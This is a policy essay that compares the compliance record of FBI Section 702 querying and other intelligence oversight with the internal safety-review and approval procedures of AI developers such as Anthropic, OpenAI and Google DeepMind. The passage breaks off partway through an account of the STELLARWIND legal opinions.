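# What the compliance record of US intelligence oversight predicts for AI lab self-governance

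## How intelligence agencies and AI developers check themselves

In US intelligence oversight, lawyers, auditors, judges and legislators check whether agencies such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) obey the law when they collect and search private communications. Many work inside the agency they check, and the system depends heavily on agencies reporting their own violations. The companies that build the most capable AI models have recently set up similar checks. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do, and has its own staff review models before release. Intelligence oversight has run for almost fifty years, and declassified court opinions and audits describe where it worked and where it failed. The AI companies have a record of about three years, much of it in documents they wrote themselves.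 The intelligence record is therefore one of the few sources of evidence on how well such checks work over decades in institutions that regard their work as urgent.

### The FISA court and Section 702

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated decades of domestic spying. The Church Committee found that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King Jr. and tried to discredit him, that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had opened Americans' mail, and that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams. Internal restraint had been weak. A former head of the FBI's domestic intelligence work testified that he had never heard a colleague ask whether a Bureau programme was lawful.

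Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. The act created the FISA court, where federal judges meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Under the original act, the government can wiretap a target only after showing a judge probable cause that the target is a foreign power or acts for one.

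Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 and which lapsed in June 2026, worked differently. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes a programme with two stages, the first of which was collection. The government targeted foreigners abroad and compelled American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. Once a year, the FISA court reviewed the procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected messages, but it did not approve individual targets. The law forbade targeting Americans, but the government still collected messages they sent to targets.

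The second stage was searching the collected communications, which four agencies received in raw form. The FBI received only the communications of targets relevant to an open, full national security investigation, about 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024. Its staff could search, or "query", these communications using a name, phone number or email address. They almost never needed a judge's order, although the results could include an American's private messages.

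### One FBI search

Suppose that in early 2025 an agent in a field office was investigating a suspected foreign spy and noticed that the suspect had been writing to an American engineer. The agent wanted to search the Section 702 data for the engineer's email address. Such a search is a "U.S. person query" because the search term identifies an American.

The FBI's search system left Section 702 data out unless the agent opted in. The agent then had to label the search term as belonging to a U.S. person and type out the facts that justified the search. The legal test required the agent to be looking for foreign intelligence, to have specific facts suggesting that the search would find some, and to choose a term that would not pull in much other material. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made it illegal to search purely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions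 such as a threat to life.

The next check was pre-approval, which requires staff to get the agreement of a named person or another office before acting. An official two-page summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), mentions only FBI attorneys as approvers, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes the requirement as approval by a supervisor or an attorney. The difference matters because a supervisor may want the case solved as much as the agent does. Certain politically sensitive searches needed approval from the Deputy Director, the FBI's second-in-command. Batch searches needed an attorney's approval because one bad justification attached to a long list of names could produce many improper searches at once.

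The first person outside the FBI to review a query was a lawyer in the National Security Division (NSD), the Justice Department office that reviews surveillance and reports violations to the FISA court. NSD had to review every U.S. person query within 180 days, so the agent might have read the results months before the review. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing also reviewed these queries. If the NSD lawyer decided that a query had failed the test, it became a compliance incident, which is an action that breaks a law, court order or approved procedure, whether or not anyone intended it. Rule 13(b) of the court's rules then required NSD to disclose it.

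The judges never saw the agent's request in advance. They reviewed the rules each year and could find the FBI's procedures unlawful, as they did in 2018, and order changes. The 2024 act also gave them explicit authority to hold officials in contempt, according to *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*.

An inspector general is a watchdog inside a government department who has statutory protections and reports to the department's head and to Congress. Inspectors general can investigate and make recommendations, but they cannot order an agency to stop. For the 2025 review, the inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people and read many documents, but they relied on NSD's legal judgements rather than reassessing individual queries. The court also learned of violations chiefly through NSD. Oversight of any single search therefore depended largely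 on NSD's reading of the agent's typed explanation, despite the appearance of several independent overseers.

Congress was the overseer furthest removed from the individual agent, and it had the most power because Section 702 would expire unless Congress renewed it. Legislators received quarterly figures on the FBI's queries and an annual report on how the FBI had disciplined staff for improper queries. The FBI also had to notify congressional leaders promptly when it ran a query about a member of Congress.

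### One model release

In the United States, an AI developer needs no regulator's approval to release a model. It follows a procedure that it wrote.

At Anthropic that procedure is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Evaluation staff first test what a model can do, for instance whether it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Internal experts then draft a risk report, the company's published assessment of the dangers its models pose and how well it has contained them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens next.

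The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve a risk report only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on competitors' models already creating much of the danger.

Risk reports also do not always coincide with model releases. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The reports have become elaborate. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims, describes a review that takes place before staff may use a new model internally, and includes a critique of the assessment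 written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model.

OpenAI has something closer to a safety review board, a group inside the developer that reviews a model or decision before it goes ahead. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

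OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but it still used the framework's levels to rate a model on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team behind it that assesses catastrophic risks in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. By November, the company was describing separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It has also begun working towards safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, still describes them as an "aspirational north star".

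The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is structured similarly. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before public release.

Outside evaluators come in late and mostly by invitation. Anthropic commits to a full external review only when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the comments can arrive after the decision. Since the autumn, Anthropic has gone further than its policy in one respect. Its chief executive writes in *We Must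 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators with access like an employee's have begun working with the company. He also proposes that the law require such evaluators, which it currently does not.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers resemble intelligence oversight without the court and Congress.

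Regulators have a limited role. California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, but leaves most of the framework's content to them. New York's RAISE Act imposes comparable duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and gives the European Commission powers to investigate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and the EU require, while the company uses its separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements outside its scaling policy. A company could therefore depart from its better-known policy without necessarily breaking any law.

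The two systems differ most in who controls the rules. A court had to approve the FBI's querying procedures every year, whereas Anthropic's policy needs approval only from the company's own board, which consults the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the first changed a central promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may be right, but the company rewrote the commitment before the situation it was worried about had arisen, and no outsider could block the change.

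### When a check constrains

A check constrains an institution if it changes what the institution does. For example, an agent might drop a search because a lawyer would refuse it, or a company might add a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. Much of what oversight offices do does not meet this standard. A log records what happened, an approval that is always granted only delays the action, and a written rationale may only justify a decision already made.

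The FBI's typed explanations show how small the difference between recording a decision and constraining it can be. When the Bureau first required a reason for each U.S. person query, in 2019, agents could pick one from a drop-down menu, which took an agent who had already decided to search only a few seconds. The FISA court doubted in 2021 that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI then made agents write out the facts for each search. Still, even the menu choices gave NSD something to review. Recording can lead to constraint later if someone with power reads the record and acts on it.

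Showing that a check made the difference is harder than defining it, because nobody can observe what the institution would have done without the check. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 percent extra computing, and companies do not usually spend that much on appearances. But OpenAI was also responding to a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and might have added the same monitoring without any framework.

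In the other case, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If it had models ready to sell, the pause was a real change of conduct. But the policy may not have caused it. The policy leaves such decisions largely to the chief executive and one other officer, so the pause may reflect Amodei's own judgement.

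A check can also be too restrictive. The number of FBI queries fell for several years and kept falling after the 2024 reforms. Several FBI and NSD witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General they feared that staff were no longer running searches they should run. The review did not analyse why queries fell, so the decline is weak evidence that the new rules worked and no evidence that they struck the right balance.

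### What the declassified record can show

Most of the evidence about these checks comes from FISA court opinions, which draw on the government's own reports of its violations, and from inspector general reviews and official statistics. This record is remarkably detailed for a secret programme. For example, it describes how a search tool's default setting included Section 702 data in searches by staff who did not know it was there. Officials must now review significant opinions for declassification within 180 days, though they can still withhold passages.

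The public learns of an incident only if someone notices it, someone judges it improper, and officials release an account of it. NSD reviewed every search that FBI staff had labelled as a U.S. person query but not every other search, so a mislabelled one could go unnoticed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General cautions that later court rulings can change which past searches count as violations.

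These filters make trends hard to interpret. For several years after 2008, NSD's auditors found no significant problem with FBI searches, but from about 2016 they found many. Agents may have become more careless, or auditors better at finding problems. In November 2020 the court concluded from NSD's findings that the failures were "more pervasive than was previously believed", so the earlier audit results had been at least partly wrong.

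The record is therefore much better evidence of how checks can fail than of how often they do, and it is even weaker evidence of when they succeed. A supervisor who talks an agent out of a search may leave no document, and an agent who expects a refusal may never ask. A count of published violations leaves out both cases, and it can make a closely audited agency look worse than one that nobody examines.

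## Getting another office's approval before acting

Unlike an audit six months later, pre-approval can stop a mistake before it harms anyone. But the person who approves an action usually works for the same institution as the person requesting it, and often shares their goals. Legal scholars have nonetheless argued that offices within one institution can restrain each other. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data between 2016 and 2025 are an unusually good test of that argument, because the FBI started with few approval requirements and added them in stages while NSD counted the violations.

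### Internal separation of powers

Neal Katyal, a law professor, named this idea in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006). The US Constitution divides power among Congress, the president and the courts, and relies on each to resist the others. Katyal argued that Congress had largely stopped resisting presidents, and that the second-best remedy was to divide power inside the executive branch. He proposed agencies with overlapping duties, mandatory review of one agency's actions by another, job protection for career officials, reports to Congress, and an impartial official to settle disputes between agencies. This design depends on offices having different loyalties. A diplomat and a general will notice different risks in the same plan, and a career lawyer whom the president cannot easily dismiss can object to both.

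*Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (Margulies 2021) applies the theory to the FBI and its parent agency, the Justice Department. The department's lawyers are supposed to act as gatekeepers, like the lawyers and accountants who stake their reputations on a company's honesty when they vouch for it to regulators. Margulies finds an early outline of this model in the 1940s, when Attorney General Francis Biddle tried to formalize FBI director J. Edgar Hoover's surveillance requests.

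The history that follows is mostly one of failure. Biddle was an imperfect regulator, and a succession of attorneys general approved most if not all of Hoover's requests, including the wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. Margulies calls this regulatory capture, meaning that the overseer comes to serve the body it oversees. Hoover knew more about each case than the lawyers did and had closer ties to powerful politicians. FISA was meant to restore the balance, but without commitment from the people who run it, Margulies writes, it "is just a flow chart". The FISA court cannot easily make up for a captured Justice Department, because it depends on the department and the FBI for accurate information.

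If this is right, an approval requirement will constrain agents only when the approver knows enough to judge a request and can refuse it without serious consequences.

### The October 2018 ruling

An FBI search of Section 702 data had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. From about 2016, NSD found that many violations of this standard happened because staff fundamentally misunderstood it. The standard required staff to judge each search term individually, but some applied one reason to a whole group, for example when checking a set of people for anything suspicious.

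Batch searches applied one justification to a whole list of terms, so this mistake could easily affect many queries at once. The FBI did not require a lawyer to approve an ordinary U.S. person query in advance. The NSA required approval for all of its U.S. person queries before the 2024 act imposed the same rule on the FBI.

The FISA court took up the problem in its 2018 annual review of the procedures. It appointed three outside lawyers to give it views other than the government's, held a hearing, and ruled on 18 October. The court approved most of the programme, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, but rejected two features of the FBI's procedures. Benger, Chertoff and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning on both in *Summary*.

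The first concerned Congress's recent requirement that agencies record every search term that identified an American. The FBI recorded all its search terms but did not mark which ones identified Americans. The government argued that marking them would force agents to research people's nationality, delay investigations and discourage searches. The court replied that it could not put such considerations above the text of the law.

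The second concerned the reasons for searches. FBI staff did not have to write down why they thought a search for an American met the standard, although staff at the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center did. The court held that, given the large number of unjustified searches, the FBI's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The outside lawyers had proposed that staff write down their reasons before reading a search's results, and the court endorsed this despite the government's complaint about paperwork. The government had offered to have FBI attorneys approve certain batch searches before anyone read the results, but the court noted that exceptions still left staff wide scope to search without approval.

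The government appealed. The appeal court upheld the ruling on records and did not decide the question of reasons, but the government adopted written reasons anyway.

In its 2018 opinion, the court concluded that the FBI and NSD lacked a common understanding of the search standard. Katyal's theory of internal separation of powers assumes two offices that may disagree about whether to act. These two had not settled what the rule meant, so requiring a lawyer's agreement might have achieved little at that point.

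### Written reasons

In 2019 the FBI changed its search systems so that users had to say whether each search term identified an American. If it did, the system ran the search but hid the contents of any Section 702 messages until the user gave a reason, which they could choose from a drop-down menu. For several years, users could still see metadata, such as who had written to whom, without giving a reason, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency.

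Serious violations continued, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists several from 2020 and 2021: a batch search for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, searches for suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and searches for members of Congress. In September 2021 the FISA court called the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient". That autumn the FBI replaced the menu with free-text explanations.

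Even then, users entered their reasons after running the search. NSD found several cases where staff used workarounds to read results without entering a reason. In September 2023 the FBI closed this gap by requiring the reason before the search ran.

The written requirement barely changed in these years. The procedures that the court approved in 2019 already called for a written justification for each U.S. person query. But the amount of thought a user needed to get past the software did change.

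Compliance improved after the menu was removed. The share of searches reviewed by NSD that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to under 1 percent in the year after April 2024. NSD and the inspector general both think written reasons contributed, because writing them made staff work through the standard before searching, but neither could say how much.

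### A new default

Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, which led staff to search it unknowingly. The FBI had designed the systems this way so that staff would not miss a threat. The Justice Department's leadership instructed the FBI to reverse the default, and it did so in one of its two main search systems in June and in the other in August.

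U.S. person queries fell by 93 percent from the first half of 2021 to the second, from about 3.17 million to about 223,000. The FISA court compared two shorter periods and said the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for the decline between them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives two other explanations. Almost all of the queries in the first half of the year came from a few large batches that one user ran in response to a Russian cyber threat. In June, the FBI had also begun to require attorneys to approve large batches.

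The year before is a fairer baseline. The FBI ran 852,894 U.S. person queries in the twelve months to November 2020 and 119,383 in the twelve months to November 2022, a fall of 86 percent. Other reforms took effect between those periods, so the default cannot explain the whole fall. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the default eliminated most of the violations that came from accidental searches. It didn't depend on anyone's judgement, and it was the least burdensome of the reforms for agents.

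### Three stages of approval

The FBI first required approval for batches of searches, where one mistake could do the most damage. NSD had traced tens of thousands of violations to batches between 2019 and 2021. From June 2021 an FBI attorney had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 every batch. After September 2023 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported only two searches within batches that failed the standard, although NSD checked every batch.

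This is the largest improvement in the FBI's record, but two facts make it less impressive. If one term in a batch of fifty fails, NSD counts all fifty as violations, so the earlier totals exaggerate the number of bad search terms. Staff also nearly stopped using the tool, which left few chances for violations. They ran 51 approved batches in the spring of 2022, none in the winter of 2023–24, and only 29 between September 2023 and May 2025.

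More recent figures are better evidence that attorney approval works. Staff ran 673 searches in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025, yet the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counts only a few violations since September 2023. Most came from misunderstandings between the attorney and the user about what the attorney had approved.

The second stage, in March 2022, covered politically sensitive searches. NSD had found improper searches involving a member of Congress and several government employees. The Justice Department's leadership then told the FBI to get its Deputy Director's approval before searching for politicians, political organisations or journalists. Searches for religious organisations and their leaders needed only an attorney's approval.

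Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general's staff that he examined every request in detail. He asked whether a search was lawful and whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He often demanded more facts, sometimes sent requests back for narrowing, and refused several. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. Some of the refused searches may well have been legal, since Abbate said he turned requests down because of how they would look or because the FBI had a less intrusive method. The check constrained the FBI in the sense that it changed what the FBI did.

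The evidence for it is thin, however. The FBI files the requests that the Deputy Director approves but does not track the others, so it could not supply an example of a refusal. The inspector general recommended recording every request. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without further protecting Americans' privacy. The inspector general disagreed and said that a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would be enough.

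After April 2024, NSD found no sensitive search that failed the legal standard, but it found nine that lacked the required approval. One user ran seven of the nine. The user had correctly described them on the request form as concerning the media, but the FBI attorney who approved the form did not remind the user that the Deputy Director also had to approve the searches.

Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules probably explained the increase, but it had not studied the matter. The FBI also got a new Deputy Director, Dan Bongino, in early 2025. One witness thought he initially reviewed requests much as Abbate had. Bongino declined to be interviewed, and without a record of refused requests, nobody outside the FBI can tell whether the standard for approval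 changed.

In the last stage, which began on 20 April 2024, Congress required prior approval for every U.S. person query, except where a search might help to prevent death or serious injury. The law allowed supervisors to approve queries, but the FBI chose to accept approval only from attorneys, usually the chief lawyer in each field office. Bongino kept that policy in 2025, although several witnesses wanted trained supervisors to share the work. The approver therefore has a different job from the agent, as Katyal's theory recommends, but still works for the FBI.

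NSD reviewed 9,089 U.S. person queries from the first year and found that 127 broke the rules. In 49 cases the user had not obtained an attorney's approval, and 23 of those fell in the first two months, when the requirement was new. Another 68 queries failed the legal standard. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, and 13 were too broad, nearly always because the user had left out a limit that the attorney had approved. The other 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

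### How much of the improvement came from approval

| Twelve months to November | U.S. person queries by the FBI | Main changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None to the search rules; menu of reasons in use |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; attorneys approve large batches; free-text reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy Director approves politically sensitive searches; new training |
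| 2023 | 57,094 | New penalties; reasons required before the search; attorneys approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Attorneys approve every U.S. person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No major change |

The reforms came too close together to separate their effects cleanly, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to estimate each one's effect. But the failure rate had already fallen from 9.4 to 3.1 percent before any attorney had to approve an ordinary U.S. person query, so that requirement cannot explain the drop.

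The FBI's own auditors saw the same pattern. They judged 82 percent of searches compliant with the standard in a sample from the year to March 2021, and 96 percent in a sample from July 2021 to March 2022. The changes between the two samples included attorney approval of large batches, the new default, and new training.

In the inspector general's figures, too, searches that didn't need prior approval broke the rules about as often as searches that did. Searches for foreigners need neither an attorney's approval nor a written reason. NSD checked 10,667 searches that staff at 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labelled as searches for foreigners, and found 149 violations. In 64 of these, staff had mislabelled a search for an American. The other 85 violations were about 0.8 percent of the searches checked. By comparison, about 0.7 percent of searches for Americans failed the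 legal standard.

Searches that no attorney had seen were thus about as likely to follow the rules as searches that an attorney had approved. The comparison is rough, because an agent can probably justify a search for a foreigner more easily, and one user committed 43 of the 85 violations while searching for spam to remove. Still, it suggests that the reforms affecting every search, such as the new default, better training and the threat of penalties, caused much of the drop in error rates.

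Approval also could not prevent most of the errors that remained. An attorney can judge whether the facts justify a search for a particular email address, but cannot stop the agent from mistyping the address later. Attorneys also had no chance to approve searches made through a filter tool, because the FBI did not count them as searches.

The effect of universal approval is easier to see in the number of U.S. person queries, which fell by 90 percent between 2023 and 2024. Margulies suggested in 2021 that the FBI limit these queries through a cap-and-trade system, but the annual number fell by more than 99 percent over the next three years without one.

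Nobody knows which searches staff have stopped running. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that a long approval form, repeated audits and fear of discipline discouraged staff from searching. Many queries return nothing, so some staff decided that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". The concern that staff were skipping necessary searches rested on second-hand evidence, since none of the interviewees who run searches admitted to being reluctant. The Justice Department also has anecdotal evidence that some staff now read Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board worries that this is inefficient, and it may also expose more private messages than a targeted search would.

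Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* reports, from an FBI letter to Congress, that the share of queries returning any Section 702 data fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025. If approval mainly removed weak searches, the remaining ones should find more. These figures do not support that, but they cover too short a period to refute it, and there is no comparable figure from before the reforms.

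Requiring approval does not have to reduce searches to almost nothing. The NSA, which already required it, ran more U.S. person queries in 2024 than in 2023 because of terrorist and cyber threats. One mid-sized FBI field office has required attorney approval for all Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners, since June 2023. Its attorneys did not find the work unreasonable, and its agents liked having "top cover", a lawyer's agreement on file in case anyone later questioned the search. That protection may make them more willing to search.

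The good results since 2024 may also need revision. EPIC, a privacy organisation, is suing for a secret FISA court opinion that reportedly describes "major compliance problems" with Section 702. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing the programme and breaking the law to conceal it. Without the opinion, nobody outside government can say whether the problems involve FBI searches or another part of the programme. The question still matters even though Section 702 has lapsed, because the government may keep operating under existing court orders for up to a year after the court issued them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the court issued the existing orders in March 2026.

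### The Deployment Safety Board

AI developers have a much shorter history of requiring approval, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists and former staff. The best-known case is the Deployment Safety Board, where OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, were supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them.

*The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that in late 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's directors learned of the test only later, when an employee mentioned it to one of them. Hagey also reports that, around the same time, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the safety board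 had approved only one.

The third lapse concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version that OpenAI released in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had given no such advice. Altman may have misunderstood a lawyer or invented the advice.

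Not all retellings of this story are independent. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote a memo for the directors before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023. In October 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that most of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. Much of the case against Altman therefore came through one colleague, though the account of GPT-4 Turbo could still be true, and the lawyer's denial supports it.

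The episode resembles the FBI's seven media searches. In each case, a lawyer's agreement, real or supposed, took the place of an approval that only someone else could give. NSD routinely reads every U.S. person query, so it was likely to notice a missing signature, but the mistake at OpenAI came to light only because Murati decided to check what Altman had said.

### What the FBI record predicts for AI developers

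Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now needs approval from anyone outside its management for an ordinary release. Their approval steps most resemble the Deputy Director's review of sensitive searches, in which a senior insider takes personal responsibility for a few important decisions.

Abbate's refusals show that a senior insider can stop an institution from doing something the law allows. But a Deputy Director has little to lose by refusing one search among thousands, while a chief executive who delays a flagship model may lose customers to a competitor and has to answer to investors for it. Katyal's theory relies on approvers whose interests differ from those of the people asking. By that standard, a chief executive is a weaker approver than an FBI attorney, who also knows that NSD will review the decision later. A check that depends on one person can also change when that person leaves, and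 outsiders may not notice if nobody records refusals.

The FBI's experience with batch searches is more encouraging. Approval produced the FBI's clearest gains on these searches, where a single decision had many consequences. A model release is in some ways like a very large batch search, since one judgement covers everything that millions of people will then do with the model. Developers are therefore right to concentrate their review on releases. They will learn from it more slowly than the FBI did, because a developer releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last, while NSD could compare thousands of similar searches and tell agents where they had gone wrong.

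Unclear standards are likely to cause trouble first. The FBI's legal test fits in a sentence, yet the Justice Department didn't issue detailed guidance with examples of proper and improper searches until November 2021, about five years after NSD noticed the misunderstandings. AI developers have to decide whether a model could "significantly" help someone make a weapon, or whether safeguards are "adequate". Their evaluators and executives will probably disagree in good faith about what such words mean, and an executive under commercial pressure will tend towards the lenient reading, as the FBI did.

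Developers should also expect errors after approval. Of the 68 U.S. person queries that failed the legal standard, 50 involved a typing error or an overly broad search. A developer could make the equivalent error by reviewing one version of a model properly, then releasing a later version or the same version with a safeguard switched off. A signature from the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive would not prevent that. The FBI's new default suggests that technical controls would be more effective, such as a release system that serves a model only if its version and settings match those the reviewers approved.

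The FBI made every major change to tighten its approval rules after a finding by NSD, an order from the FISA court, an instruction from the Justice Department or an act of Congress. The Bureau first responded to the 2018 ruling with a drop-down menu, which it removed only after a second rebuke from the court. AI developers' first approval procedures are likely to have similar weaknesses, and those weaknesses are likely to last longer because no outside body routinely reads the developers' individual approval decisions.

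Requiring approval led to fewer searches at the FBI, but at an AI developer it is more likely to lead to arguments that a model needs no review because it is only a minor update or another office has already cleared it. An agent who finds approval too much trouble can skip the search, usually without anyone knowing, while a product team cannot quietly drop a finished model.

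## Deciding what a rule covers: the institution's own lawyers

An approval rule applies only to actions that someone has classified as needing approval. FBI attorneys must approve every U.S. person query, but they never see a search that the Bureau's software does not classify as a query. A covered activity is one that the institution treats as falling under a rule, and therefore records, counts and sends for review. The institution's own lawyers usually decide, often in secret, which activities are covered. An auditor who later checks the covered activities for mistakes won't see the ones the lawyers left out.

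### One lawyer's opinions

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept communications inside the United States without the court orders that FISA normally required. The programme, code-named STELLARWIND, collected the contents of calls and emails where one party was a suspected terrorist. It also collected metadata, records of who contacted whom and when. Bush had signed 43 authorizations for it by December 2006.

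The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) interviewed about 200 people about the President's Surveillance Program. They found that David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, drafted the first authorization. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, advised him on what was technically useful. According to Hayden, nobody else from the NSA, including its general counsel, helped with the drafting.

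The legal advice came from John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions normally bind the rest of the executive branch. Until he left in May 2003, Yoo was the only person in that office whom the White House had cleared to know about the programme. It never cleared his supervisor. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked the White House to clear his deputy, Larry Thompson, but it did not.

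Yoo wrote his first opinion on the programme after it had begun. In September 2001 he had written about a hypothetical programme. Ashcroft certified the actual programme as lawful on 4 October, the day he learned of it, and Yoo's opinion supporting it followed on 2 November. Yoo noted in the opinion that, because of secrecy and time pressure, it had not gone through the office's usual editing and review.

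Yoo conceded that the authorization was "in tension with FISA". His solution was to treat FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure that guarantees a wiretap is lawful without being the only lawful way to conduct one. By its own terms, the act was the only way. Yoo argued that reading FISA as exclusive would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power to defend the country, and that lawyers should avoid such a reading unless Congress had clearly demanded it.

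Yoo's analysis did not mention FISA's section on war, which lets the government wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. This was a serious gap, because Congress had evidently thought about wartime surveillance and set a limit on it.

Few people could have pointed this out. Jack Goldsmith, who later ran the Office of Legal Counsel, writes in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that before he arrived, even the NSA's own lawyers could not see the Justice Department's analysis of what their agency was doing. They knew the attorney general had approved the programme but could not check his reasoning.

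The law did not require the attorney general's certification, but the White House wanted it anyway. According to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said that it reassured the NSA and the private companies whose cooperation the programme needed, and that it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated. Ashcroft's signature thus mattered most to people who could not check the reasoning behind it.

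Each renewal also needed a memorandum showing that the terrorist threat persisted. The CIA analysts who drafted the first memoranda did not know what they were for. When a draft made a weak case for renewal, the agency's lawyers asked the analysts to revise it or add information about threats. No CIA director ever declined to sign one of the memoranda.

### The confrontation of March 2004

When Yoo left, the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department lawyer, to replace him as the attorney general's adviser on the programme. Philbin noticed the missing wartime section. In August 2003 he told Ashcroft that Yoo's reasoning was flawed but his conclusions were probably sound, and that Ashcroft should keep certifying the programme.

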